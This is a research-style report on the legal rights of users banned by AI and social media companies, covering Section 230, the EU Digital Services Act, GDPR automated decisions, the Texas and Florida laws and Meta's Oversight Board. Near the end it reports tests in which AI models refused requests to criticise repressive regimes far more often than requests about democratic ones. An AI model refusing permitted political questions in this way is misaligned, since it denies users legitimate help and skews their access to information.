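After the 2021 rulings, companies operating in Germany had a good reason to promise their users a procedure, whereas companies in the United States have a good reason to promise nothing. The law professor Eric Goldman explains why in *Another Example of How “Notice and Explanations” Requirements are a Liability Trap*, using the case of Shared.com, a publisher that ran articles and advertisements on Facebook. Facebook's terms said it would use "good faith efforts" to give notice before ending a publisher's place in one of its programmes. Shared.com claimed that it lost access three times without warning, and that Facebook also failed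 to explain why it rejected some advertisements. In 2022 a judge let these claims go ahead. In 2025 the court dismissed what was left of the case, mainly because Shared.com had sued too late.

Goldman would have advised Facebook not to make such promises, or to word them too loosely to be enforced. He also argues that notice is wasted on spammers and trolls, and that a duty to explain would lead to endless lawsuits over whether each explanation was accurate and detailed enough. The worry about lawsuits is reasonable if judges have to assess the quality of explanations, but it has less force against a narrow duty to name the rule and show the message, because a court could quickly check compliance.

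Most other contract claims fail because of termination clauses. Some terms list the grounds for closing an account. YouTube's, as quoted in the Internet Defamation Blog's *Can you use the Terms of Service of Twitter, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok*, include a material or repeated breach of the agreement, but also cases where YouTube "reasonably" believes that the user has behaved in certain ways, so a mistaken ban can still be permitted. In November 2025 the Northern District of California (2025), the federal trial court that covers San Francisco, rejected a claim under YouTube's termination clause for the second time in the same lawsuit. Anthropic's terms protect users even less, because a suspected violation is enough to close an account.

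*Online Account Terminations/Content Removals*, a study that Goldman co-wrote, found that courts had rejected lawsuits over account terminations and content removals across the board, and he has kept listing such cases since. Goldman (2025), in *More Account Termination Cases Fail in Court*, lists dozens of failed cases. Some plaintiffs argued that Facebook was a state actor, and one argued that it was a public trust.

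Many users never reach a judge. Online services often require customers to take disputes to private arbitration individually, with no class actions, according to the law firm Vondran Legal. An arbitrator is independent of the company, unlike a reviewer on its safety team. However, arbitration is usually private, so one user's win sets no precedent for others. Terms of service also tend to cap damages. If the cap is a year's fees, a subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, less than most lawyers charge for an hour. Business customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

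### Section 230

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Courts have held that choosing what to take down is part of publishing, so the law blocks most lawsuits over deleted posts and closed accounts. For example, the California Court of Appeal relied on it in *Murphy v. Twitter, Inc.* to reject all of a banned user's claims under California law.

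Judges disagree about whether Section 230 also covers a failure to give notice or hear an appeal. Louis Ligon, a candidate for the Georgia state senate in 2024, paid Meta $653 for six Facebook advertisements that were supposed to run for ten days but ran for part of one. Meta then suspended the advertisements, his campaign pages and his personal accounts, and he said that the appeal links it sent him did not work. In *Ligon III v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a judge in the Northern District of California held that Section 230 protected the suspensions but not the missing notice and broken appeal, because a company doesn't act as a publisher when it offers notice and appeals. Ligon still lost because Meta was not a state actor and its terms allowed it to reject advertisements at any time.

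On the same day, another judge of the same court ruled against Andrew and Tristan Tate, influencers who had lost six Instagram accounts, and applied Section 230 to the alleged promises of notice and appeal as well. Their lawyer could not point to any such promise during an hour of argument. Goldman prefers this ruling in *Meta Defeats Two More Account Termination/Content Removal Lawsuits*, reasoning that a user needs notice and an appeal only because the company has decided not to publish something. He also suspects that right-wing plaintiffs bring a disproportionate share of these cases, and warns that powerful people could use new procedural rights to their own advantage.

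Most of the contract claims that Section 230 did not bar relied on a specific promise. The Northern District of California let the writer Alex Berenson pursue claims against Twitter over assurances the company had given him personally, although the court found no sign that Twitter had suspended him in bad faith.

| Lawsuit | What the user relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King v. Facebook (2021) | An implied promise to explain why content came down | This part of the claim survived Section 230 |
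| Al-Ahmed v. Twitter (2022) | A term promising an explanation for suspensions | Survived Section 230 |
| Berenson v. Twitter (2022) | Direct assurances about whether his posts broke a new policy | The contract claim went ahead |
| Shared.com v. Meta (2022) | Promises of notice and explanations | Went ahead, but failed in 2025 |
| Ligon v. Meta (2026) | No proper notice and a broken appeal link | Survived Section 230, but failed on the merits |

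It is unclear how much of this applies to AI companies. Section 230 protects a service that handles other people's information, and a chatbot's answers come at least partly from the company's own model. Users write the prompts, but the company normally doesn't publish them. Closing a programmer's account therefore looks more like ending a software subscription than removing a post. An AI company would have a better argument for protection where users share their work publicly, such as in a feed of generated videos. It could also try to rely on a separate part of Section 230 that protects blocking objectionable material in good faith.

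If Section 230 does not cover ordinary AI accounts, their users are in a somewhat better legal position than people banned from Facebook. Federal law might block a fair-procedure claim under *Potvin* against a social media company, but a court hearing such a claim against an AI company could then at least consider how much power the company has.

### When a provider cuts off a rival

Some customers lose access without being accused of breaking a rule. Windsurf, a start-up that makes a coding assistant, used a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, according to Ramzanali and Rajan, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would cut off the start-up's direct access to some Claude models within five days. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that "it would be odd for us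 to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic sells its own coding assistant, Claude Code. Some of Windsurf's frustrated users left for competitors.

Windsurf's sale to OpenAI never closed. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company bought the rest. A conversation before the cutoff might have revealed that the deal was not final, but Anthropic's reason was commercial, so Windsurf had no accusation to answer. *Potvin* would probably not have helped either. Windsurf survived and went on to offer more than 20 models, including Claude, which suggests that an ordinary company in that business could manage without direct access for a while.

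In January 2026 Anthropic reportedly restricted use of Claude by xAI, a rival AI company that had been using it through Anthropic's customer Cursor, a coding tool. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite a Federal Trade Commission investigation, which found that a large cloud company had moved a start-up down the queue for scarce chips to serve an AI developer it partnered with.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for companies that sell access to their models. It borrows from the Communications Act of 1934, which barred telephone companies from unreasonable discrimination. A provider would have to offer the same price, speed and access to similarly situated customers, including its own products and firms it has invested in. It could not charge customers for switching to another model, or use a customer's confidential business information to compete with that customer. It would also have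 to publish its policies on refusing service. Ramzanali and Rajan say the rule would have prevented Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

That may depend on the words "similarly situated". Anthropic could argue that a customer about to join its main competitor is in a different situation from other customers, and that computing capacity is scarce enough to save for long-term partners. It could add that a competitor might use access to its models for distillation. But start-ups will be reluctant to build on a model if its owner can withdraw it once they succeed.

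American law has dealt with similar conflicts before. Sitaraman, in a history of exclusion from railways, telephones, banks and other essential services, finds that companies could turn people away, but that rules and procedures governed when and how. Under *Jackson*, such regulation does not make a company part of the state, and a neutrality statute would not depend on the company being part of the state.

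The draft statute has exceptions for foreign adversaries, legal obligations, and malicious, fraudulent or illegal activity. The last exception is misworded. Read literally, it only relieves providers of any duty to protect against such activity, when it must be meant to permit them to do so. More importantly, the draft does not give customers notice, reasons or a hearing. A company that wanted to get rid of a competitor could call the competitor's heavy traffic a security incident, and the competitor might have to sue to find out whether that was true. Ramzanali and Rajan leave enforcement to Congress, and suggest that state attorneys general and private parties might be able to sue.

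The Benton Institute's *Even Under Kind Masters* summarises a proposal by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, that would fill part of this gap for internet platforms. Users would get notice, a chance to challenge a decision before it takes effect, and an impartial tribunal. Some rules would apply to every platform and others only to dominant ones, which would spare small companies the expense. But dominance is hard to define for AI models. According to the Menlo estimates, OpenAI's share of spending on model access fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% two years later, when Anthropic had 40%. A list of dominant companies made in 2023 might have left out Anthropic.

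## ChatGPT under the EU Digital Services Act, and the Texas and Florida laws

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes internet companies explain their decisions and hear complaints about them. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, placed ChatGPT in the Act's strictest tier, which covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This did not give people banned from ChatGPT a new right of appeal, because the rules on appeals apply to online platforms such as Facebook, and the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. European users may have other rights against a ban, the most useful of which probably come from data protection law. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws meant to create rights similar to those in the Act, and both laws reached the U.S. Supreme Court.

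### The layers of the Act

The Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates intermediaries, which are services that carry or store other people's information. All intermediaries have a few basic duties. Hosting services, which store information at a user's request, have more. Online platforms have still more, because they also make that information available to the public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives cloud storage as an example of hosting, and social networks, marketplaces and app stores as examples of platforms.

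The Council of the EU (2022) published the final text, which attaches the main procedural rights to these layers as follows.

| Article | What a user gets | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms, which the company must enforce proportionately and with regard for users' basic rights | All intermediaries |
| 17 | A statement of reasons | Hosting services |
| 20 | A free complaint to the company, with qualified staff supervising the answer | Online platforms, except small ones |
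| 21 | Review by an independent body | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 23 | A warning before suspension for frequently posting clearly illegal content | Online platforms, except small ones |
| 34, 35 and 37 | No individual right, but the company must assess and reduce risks and pay for yearly audits | Very large platforms and search engines |

Article 17 could help a banned AI user a good deal. It applies when a hosting service closes an account, or cuts off all or part of its service, because of information the user provided. By the day the restriction starts, the company must tell the user what facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which rule it thinks the user broke and why, and how to contest the decision. Anthropic's final reply to the father whose ban led to the No AI Lockout campaign would fall well short of this because it did not name a rule. The "Mass Casualty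 Weapons" notice in the *Doe* case would probably fail too, because it gave a category but no facts.

Article 17 does not cover bulk commercial spam, so companies don't have to write to the operators of thousands of fake accounts. It also covers only restrictions based on content, so someone banned for signing up from an unsupported country or failing an age check would have to rely on other rules.

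Article 20 gives platform users at least six months to complain. The company must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong, must give reasons for its answer, and may not leave the answer entirely to software. If Article 20 applied to the ban of the ChatGPT user in the Baltic states, and the rejection of that user's appeal really was automatic, OpenAI broke the law.

Under Article 21, the user could also have gone to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The company pays the body's fees even when it wins, unless the user acted in bad faith. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the company, and both sides only have to engage in good faith.

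Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and to warn them first. The platform must consider how much of the person's material was illegal, how serious it was and, if possible, what the person intended. The warning requirement covers only these suspensions. Most AI bans are for breaking a company's own rules, so Article 23 would not require a warning before them even if an AI chat counted as a platform.

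Hosting services have another duty that is relevant to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Article 18 requires them to inform the police promptly if they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life, including one that is "likely to take place". In 2025, OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police was an imminent and credible risk, which is arguably higher. If a private chat counts as hosting, OpenAI has a legal duty to report some of its European users, although it denies having had a duty to warn in the Florida State University case. Article 18 does not require the company to ever tell the user about the report.

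### Which layer covers a chat

ChatGPT became the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports that an average of 185.6 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month in the six months to 30 September 2026, about four times the threshold. The hard part was classifying the service. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

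Under the Act, a company that stores other people's content is generally not liable for that content until it knows the content is illegal. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, and so given OpenAI this protection for text that its own product writes. The article also cites a Politico report that the search engine designation leaves most conversations uncovered. For instance, the Act would cover a request for the names of candidates in a local election, but might not cover a conversation about whom to vote for.

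The Commission had not published the full decision when these articles appeared in early September, so its scope was partly unclear. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They think the chat function is arguably one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

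Designation under the Digital Services Act gives OpenAI more duties but leaves the Act's lower layers of duties unchanged. What OpenAI owes a user it has banned therefore still depends on what that user was doing.

Private chat is the most common case, and the one where it is least clear how the Act applies. OpenAI stores users' prompts and files so that they can return to a conversation later, which sounds like hosting. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treats ChatGPT as a hybrid hosting service. OpenAI could answer that people come for the model's replies and that storage is incidental. If it is hosting, a banned user is entitled to a statement of reasons. But it is hard to see how Articles 20 and 21 could apply, because a private chat is not available to the public.

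The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service but does not say which of its three kinds of intermediary service (transmission, temporary storage or hosting) a search engine is. Someone who loses only ChatGPT's search feature can rely on Article 14, but perhaps on nothing more specific.

People who publish something have the strongest rights. ChatGPT users can build customised versions called GPTs and offer them in a public store. If OpenAI removes a teacher's GPT from the store, the teacher probably has a right to reasons, a complaint and outside review. If OpenAI closes a novelist's whole account over a private chat about torture, the novelist probably has a right only to reasons, despite losing much more. If OpenAI closed the teacher's whole account over a private chat, the teacher could argue that OpenAI runs a platform and that Article 20 covers any decision by a platform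 to close an account. OpenAI would reply that it closed the account as a chat provider. No court seems to have decided the point.

### What the strictest tier adds

By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with the extra duties, such as assessing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) lists yearly risk assessments, audits, data access for researchers and an internal compliance function among the changes, but no appeal for users.

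Some of these duties could still help banned users indirectly. The risk assessment must consider how the company enforces its terms and must cover freedom of expression, among other rights. If wrongful bans proved common, the company might have to change how it reviews them. The yearly audit must also check compliance with the lower layers, so an auditor could examine whether OpenAI enforces its terms proportionately and whether its notices satisfy Article 17, if that article applies. Vetted researchers can request data on risks to fundamental rights, and a sample of bans would be an obvious request. OpenAI must also give users a short summary of its terms, including the remedies available to them.

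But an audit the following winter would be little help to a novelist who lost an account in February. The novelist could complain to the national regulator, and the Act also lets users claim damages for losses caused by a company's breach of the Act. Those losses will usually be small for a subscriber paying €20 a month.

Users can more easily test whether a company complies with Article 12 of the Digital Services Act, which requires every intermediary to offer a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. OpenAI's help page lists an AI chat window as the contact point for EU users, along with a US toll-free phone number. Whether this is enough depends on how easily they can reach a person.

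### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Both companies publish yearly reports under the Act, which suggest how much of their business they think it covers. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* is broad, covering ChatGPT, its search feature, GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora. OpenAI issued it under the articles on platforms as well as those on intermediaries, so the company evidently accepts that at least one of its services is a platform. The letter says that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" through Article 20 complaints, but does not say whether these include a ban over a private chat.

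OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, includes ChatGPT accounts that the company closed over content. This suggests that OpenAI thinks the Act covers those bans, though it may have reported more than it had to out of caution. The report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can eventually close the account. The individual violations "typically" came from human review, and users "generally" got an appeal that a person examined. These are descriptions of OpenAI's practice, which it could change.

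Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is narrower. It covers May to December 2025 and only the aspects of Claude.ai that Anthropic thinks fall under the Act, which it does not list. Web search is presumably one, because the report mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. The report also mentions action against accounts, but does not make clear whether Anthropic thinks it owes a statement of reasons to a European banned over a private chat.

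The Act requires companies to report how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic put these numbers in separate data files, using templates that the Commission designed with social media in mind. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service, so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. It also counts each measure separately when it takes several over one piece of content. OpenAI's figures cover all of ChatGPT and Anthropic's cover only parts of Claude.ai, so the company with more reversals might just have reported on more of its service.

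Companies must also give the possible error rate of their automated tools, which would be the most useful figure for judging bans. In its 2024 narrative, OpenAI instead described staff training and reported that a new moderation model had improved by 42% on an internal test, so readers cannot work out from this how many people were wrongly banned.

### How outside review has worked for social media

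The best evidence on Article 21 comes from Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body certified by the Irish media regulator. It takes disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, but not about AI companies. When a user submits a dispute, the centre asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default.

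| | November 2024 to August 2025 | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | 9,822 | More than 24,000 |
| Disputes within the centre's scope | 3,337 | About 12,400 |
| Decisions | 1,565 | About 10,300 |
| Decisions against the platform by default | 52% | 72% |
| Decisions against the platform after review | 25% | 17% |
| Decisions for the platform | 23% | 12% |

The first column comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) and the second from its *Transparency Report* (2026). The reporting periods overlap by five months, so the columns can't be added.

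In the first period, 77% of decisions went against the platform, but two thirds of those were defaults, which show only that the platform sent nothing. When the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform about half the time in the first period and 59% of the time in the second. These rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because people with strong cases are more likely to take a dispute this far.

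The process has worked worst for account suspensions, the closest match to an AI ban. The centre began accepting these disputes in June 2025, and they soon became its largest category. By March 2026 more than 5,000 were within its scope, but it had received the content and ruled on it in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. More than 4,600 of the disputes involved Meta, which sent content in fewer than 100.

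Some platforms told the centre they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, some sent only the user's profile description, and some argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations, which the centre says is incorrect. The sample is therefore small, and the platforms in effect chose it. If they sent the cases they were most confident about, the true error rate among disputed suspensions is above 35%.

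A default decision restores an account only if the platform chooses to act on it, and the centre says platforms rarely report whether they have. Frustrated users write to the centre every week. In one successful case, a Romanian TikTok user had lost an account over an alleged breach of the hate speech rules. The centre watched the video and found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok restored the account.

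Some people doubt how independent such a body can be. RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* notes that the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board provided its start-up money and that platforms now fund it through a fee for each case. Those fees could also lead a body to favour users, because users choose which certified body to use, and one that often sides with them will attract more cases and more income. The Act tries to limit this by forbidding bodies to pay their members according to the outcome.

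Extending this system to AI companies would make the evidence harder to supply. A social media suspension often rests on a particular post, while a ban for preparing a cyberattack might rest on weeks of conversation. The company would have to send an outsider a long private record, possibly including dangerous instructions. The user could consent to the disclosure, but that would not make the instructions safe to share. The centre also excludes cases involving hacked accounts and child-abuse material, where an innocent AI user may most need outside help.

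### Automated decisions under the GDPR

A person banned from a private chat may do better under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

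This applies whether ChatGPT is a search engine, a host or a platform. A ban must first be significant enough to qualify. European data protection authorities cite the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect, which should cover a paying subscriber. A free user might have to show that the loss mattered, for example because they used the tool for work.

In July 2024 an Amsterdam court accepted an argument of that kind against X, formerly Twitter. X had made Danny Mekić's account harder to find after its automated system wrongly linked one of his posts, which criticised EU plans on child-abuse material, to the abuse itself. The court held that this affected him significantly because he used the account professionally. In a parallel case, it found that X had not given him the reasons the Digital Services Act requires.

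The next question is whether the decision was fully automated. A company will often say that an employee confirmed it. In 2023 Amsterdam's court of appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber closed drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Later that year the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. So a ban may still fall under Article 22 if a reviewer spent only a few seconds approving a classifier's result. Anthropic was closing accounts so quickly in early 2026 that a person is unlikely to have considered each one closely.

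People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that a company must explain, in terms an ordinary person can understand, how it used their data to reach the decision. If the company claims trade secrets, a regulator or court weighs its interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. AI companies will say that explaining a classifier teaches people to evade it, and this procedure at least lets someone independent check that claim.

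In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed. A company could rely on its contract with a user to justify an automated decision, even if a human could have made the same decision. That would make automated bans easier to justify, but users would keep the right to human review afterwards, which matters most to a banned user.

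The EU's AI Act adds little. Its right to an explanation covers decisions based on high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring and credit. These areas do not include enforcing a company's terms of service.

### Texas and Florida

Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that gave social media users some of the same rights, mainly because their legislators believed that platforms were silencing conservatives. The laws combined these procedural rights with much more controversial rules on what content platforms had to carry.

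Texas's law, HB 20, applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States. A platform that removed a post had to tell the user, explain why and allow an appeal, which it had to decide within 14 working days. The law also barred platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed.

Florida's SB 7072 did not require platforms to offer appeals, but it did require a more detailed notice. A platform that removed a post or banned a user had to send written notice within seven days, with a "thorough rationale" and an explanation of how it had learned of the material. Banned users could retrieve their data for 60 days. The law also restricted bans of political candidates and let users sue for up to $100,000 per claim.

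NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged both laws, and the appeals courts disagreed with each other. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, held that most of Florida's restrictions on moderation probably violated the First Amendment. It considered the notice rule separately, under a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services if this isn't unduly burdensome. The judges thought the rule was too burdensome. YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in a single quarter, and a platform that had to justify each removal thoroughly, or risk $100,000 each time, might stop moderating. The judges let the 60-day data rule stand.

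Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the entire Texas law. It held that platforms were not speaking when they removed posts. It applied the same 1985 test as the Eleventh Circuit to the notice and appeals requirements, but decided that the platforms had shown only practical and financial burdens and had not explained how an appeals process would burden their speech.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set aside both rulings. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. Because NetChoice had asked for the laws to be struck down entirely, the courts needed to look beyond Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page to things like direct messages, and perhaps to services such as Gmail or Uber. Justice Kagan also wrote for the majority that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and arranges other people's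 posts in a feed, and that Texas could not interfere with this to get the balance of views it preferred.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether states may require notice and appeals. It sent both cases back to the lower courts to work out the laws' scope and to ask, for each kind of service, whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. In September 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism, reasoning that this would force companies to take a position on controversial questions.

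### Could a state do the same for AI companies?

Neither law was written with chatbots in mind. Texas's covers only platforms where users communicate with other users, so it leaves out a person talking to Claude. Florida's covers any information service or search engine that gives many users access to a server, if the company has more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly participants. Read literally, this includes ChatGPT and Claude, and the rule on bans applies even to users who have never posted in public.

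AI companies would object on First Amendment grounds, but their position is somewhat weaker than Facebook's. *Moody* protects the choices a company makes in assembling other people's speech into its own product, and closing a programmer's account involves no such choice. A provider could argue that its usage policy expresses its values and that its model's answers are its own speech. That would be a good argument against a law that forced the model to answer, but a law that only required reasons for a ban would change neither the policy nor the answers.

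Justice Barrett raised another difficulty for the companies in her separate opinion in *Moody*. She asked whether a platform makes an expressive choice at all if it hands its moderation to an AI tool and lets the tool decide what counts as hateful. A provider that bans people largely by classifier would have to answer that question.

The burden of sending notices would also be lighter for an AI company. Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in half a year, while YouTube removed a billion comments in a quarter, and a company can fill in much of a notice automatically from the record that led to the ban. Courts could still strike down a law over the size of its penalties. If 1,000 banned Floridians each won the maximum under SB 7072, the company would owe $100 million, and it might respond by banning fewer dangerous people. A law with modest fines that only the state's attorney general could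 seek would be more likely to survive.

Such a law would also be easier to defend if it required only facts. A company can name the rule and show the message without taking a position on anything. But explaining why a conversation was needlessly cruel to Claude may depend on whether a model can be wronged, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that a state can't force a company to publish its views on that. A notice to one user is less vulnerable to this argument than a public report, but the company would surely make the argument anyway.

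If EU law already requires OpenAI and Anthropic to write statements of reasons for some users in France, the companies will find it harder to convince a judge that writing the same statement for someone in Texas is an undue burden.

Section 230 might also override part of such a law, though it probably protects AI companies less than social media companies. The Justice Department may challenge the law too, since President Trump ordered it in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A state could reduce the risk by passing a general consumer law that requires any company closing a paid online account to say why and let the customer reply. Such a law would not single out AI or speech, so a court would have much less to object to.

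## Facebook's Oversight Board and the research on platform appeals

The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up voluntarily, is the best-known attempt by a technology company to let outsiders review its decisions. Facebook, now called Meta, announced the plan in 2018 while facing criticism over privacy and hate speech, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its members are experts from around the world who decide whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up, and Meta has promised to obey their rulings. They also make wider recommendations, which Meta may reject but must answer publicly. The Board is still the only body of its kind, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, and no AI company has created anything similar for its users.

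### Trump's indefinite suspension

On January 6, 2021, while rioters were inside the U.S. Capitol, President Trump posted a video in which he told them to go home and said "We love you." Within two hours he posted a written statement ending "Remember this day forever!" Facebook removed both posts for praising people involved in violence and blocked him from posting for 24 hours. The next day it extended the block "indefinitely". Two weeks later, with Trump out of office, it asked the Board whether the indefinite block had been right.

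The Oversight Board's *Former President Trump's suspension*, published in May 2021, upheld Facebook's block on Trump but rejected making it indefinite. Facebook's published rules let it remove a post, suspend an account for a set time or close it permanently. They did not mention indefinite suspension, and Facebook gave the Board no example of having used it before. Facebook also had not said what would have to change for Trump to return. The Board gave Facebook six months to choose a defined penalty and refused to pick one itself. It wrote that Facebook was trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and then referring the case to the Board.

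The Board took its standards from international human rights law, which normally binds states. Facebook had endorsed United Nations principles that ask businesses to respect human rights voluntarily, so the Board applied the conditions under which a state may restrict speech: the rule must be clear, the aim legitimate, and the measure no harsher than necessary. This is roughly the test that a court would apply to a government. Trump did not have to show state action, because Facebook had agreed to the review in advance.

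Facebook argued that it needed flexibility in an unprecedented emergency. The Board accepted this argument for the first days, but not as a reason to leave a user in uncertainty for months. People banned by an AI company can face similar uncertainty while they appeal, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a deadline for answering.

In June Facebook announced a two-year suspension for Trump, counted from January 7. *In Response to Oversight Board, Trump Suspended for Two Years* (Clegg, 2021) explained that experts would assess at the end of that period whether the risk to public safety had receded, and that Trump would face quickly escalating penalties if he broke the rules again. Facebook also published its system of strikes and accepted 15 of the Board's 19 recommendations in full. But it wrote the two-year penalty in June and applied it to conduct in January, which a criminal court could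 not have done. The Board had more or less invited this by demanding a defined penalty when no suitable rule existed.

Meta decided in January 2023 that the risk had receded and let Trump back. He had also sued, arguing that Facebook had acted for the government. A judge had dismissed his similar case against Twitter, but Meta settled for $25 million in January 2025, days after he returned to office. The settlement probably reflects who he was more than the strength of his claim.

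Facebook did not fully answer nine of the Board's 46 questions. The nine appear to include a question about whether politicians or their staff had contacted the company about the suspension. A user who suspects official pressure would need that information, but the Board could not compel Facebook to answer.

### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

Very few users get a ruling from the Oversight Board, as Trump did, because it looks for cases that raise wider questions. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 cases submitted that year and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 submissions. Nearly half of those decisions were short summary rulings. Through December 2021, users had sent the Board more than a million appeals, and it had issued 20 decisions.

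The Board's recommendations are meant to make up for this. It had made 317 by August 2025 and counts 74% of them as implemented, in progress or already Meta's practice. That figure is generous, because published evidence shows full implementation of 60 and partial implementation of 47, while most of the others in the 74% are still in progress or are supported only by Meta's word.

Some of the changes reached many people, though. Meta began letting users add context to an appeal, for example that a post was satire. In February 2024 it received more than seven million appeals from people whose posts it had removed as hateful, and 80% of those who appealed used the option. Since 2025, people who break a less serious rule for the first time have been able to avoid a strike by completing a short lesson. Over three months, nearly three million people started a lesson, and more than 80% finished.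 An AI company could offer the same option to someone whose first violation seems to come from not knowing the policy.

### The Board's first case on a ban

Users can appeal to the Board over posts, but its charter does not let them appeal over a closed account. Meta can refer such cases itself, and in 2026 it referred a permanent ban, the subject of the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). The banned Instagram user, who had more than 70,000 followers, had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta acted on those posts only after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew.

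The Board upheld the ban but criticised most of the rules and penalties surrounding it. One of Meta's pages said that five strikes could lead to a 30-day restriction on posting, and another said ten. Instagram had no temporary suspensions. Its only penalty between removing a post and closing the account was to stop the user from broadcasting live, which Meta had done to the man ten times. That seems unlikely to deter somebody who posts pictures.

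More than 750 people submitted comments that met the Board's terms. Many reported that Meta had banned them for child abuse material they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. Others had lost accounts after someone hijacked them. The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. It said companies should tell users which rule they were found to have broken, disclose any part automation or a government request played, and keep the reasons available to people who can no longer log in. It also said appeals should let users argue their case in writing and should not just rerun the case through the same software.

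The Board never heard from the banned man because the case came from Meta's referral, not his appeal. It did have a statement from the journalist, who alleged a history of violence, and it withheld some of her evidence from the decision for her safety. The bullseyes would probably have justified the ban whatever he said. Still, the ruling is an awkward start on due process because it rests partly on evidence the accused could not answer.

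The Board also wants companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. That could protect people like the journalist, but a mistaken ban at one company might then lead to bans at others.

### Looking for work at AI companies

The Board's future is uncertain. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Meta committed money to keep the Board going through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reports that Meta cut the budget significantly this year, has signalled further cuts and may stop paying after 2028. The money sits in an irrevocable trust, so Meta cannot take it back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decline to add more.

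In July 2026 the Board published tests of ten AI models, including OpenAI's and Google's. The models refused requests to criticise repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* noted that no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board. Meta describes the Board as a possible resource for the whole industry but, according to Tolomia, has not agreed to changes in its governing documents.

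Individual Board members have made the case too. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel objects that the document Anthropic wrote to shape Claude's character gives users no notice, reasons or appeal. Anthropic does hear appeals against bans, but other documents cover them. Her complaint is stronger for refusals, because someone whose political question Claude declines has no way to appeal.

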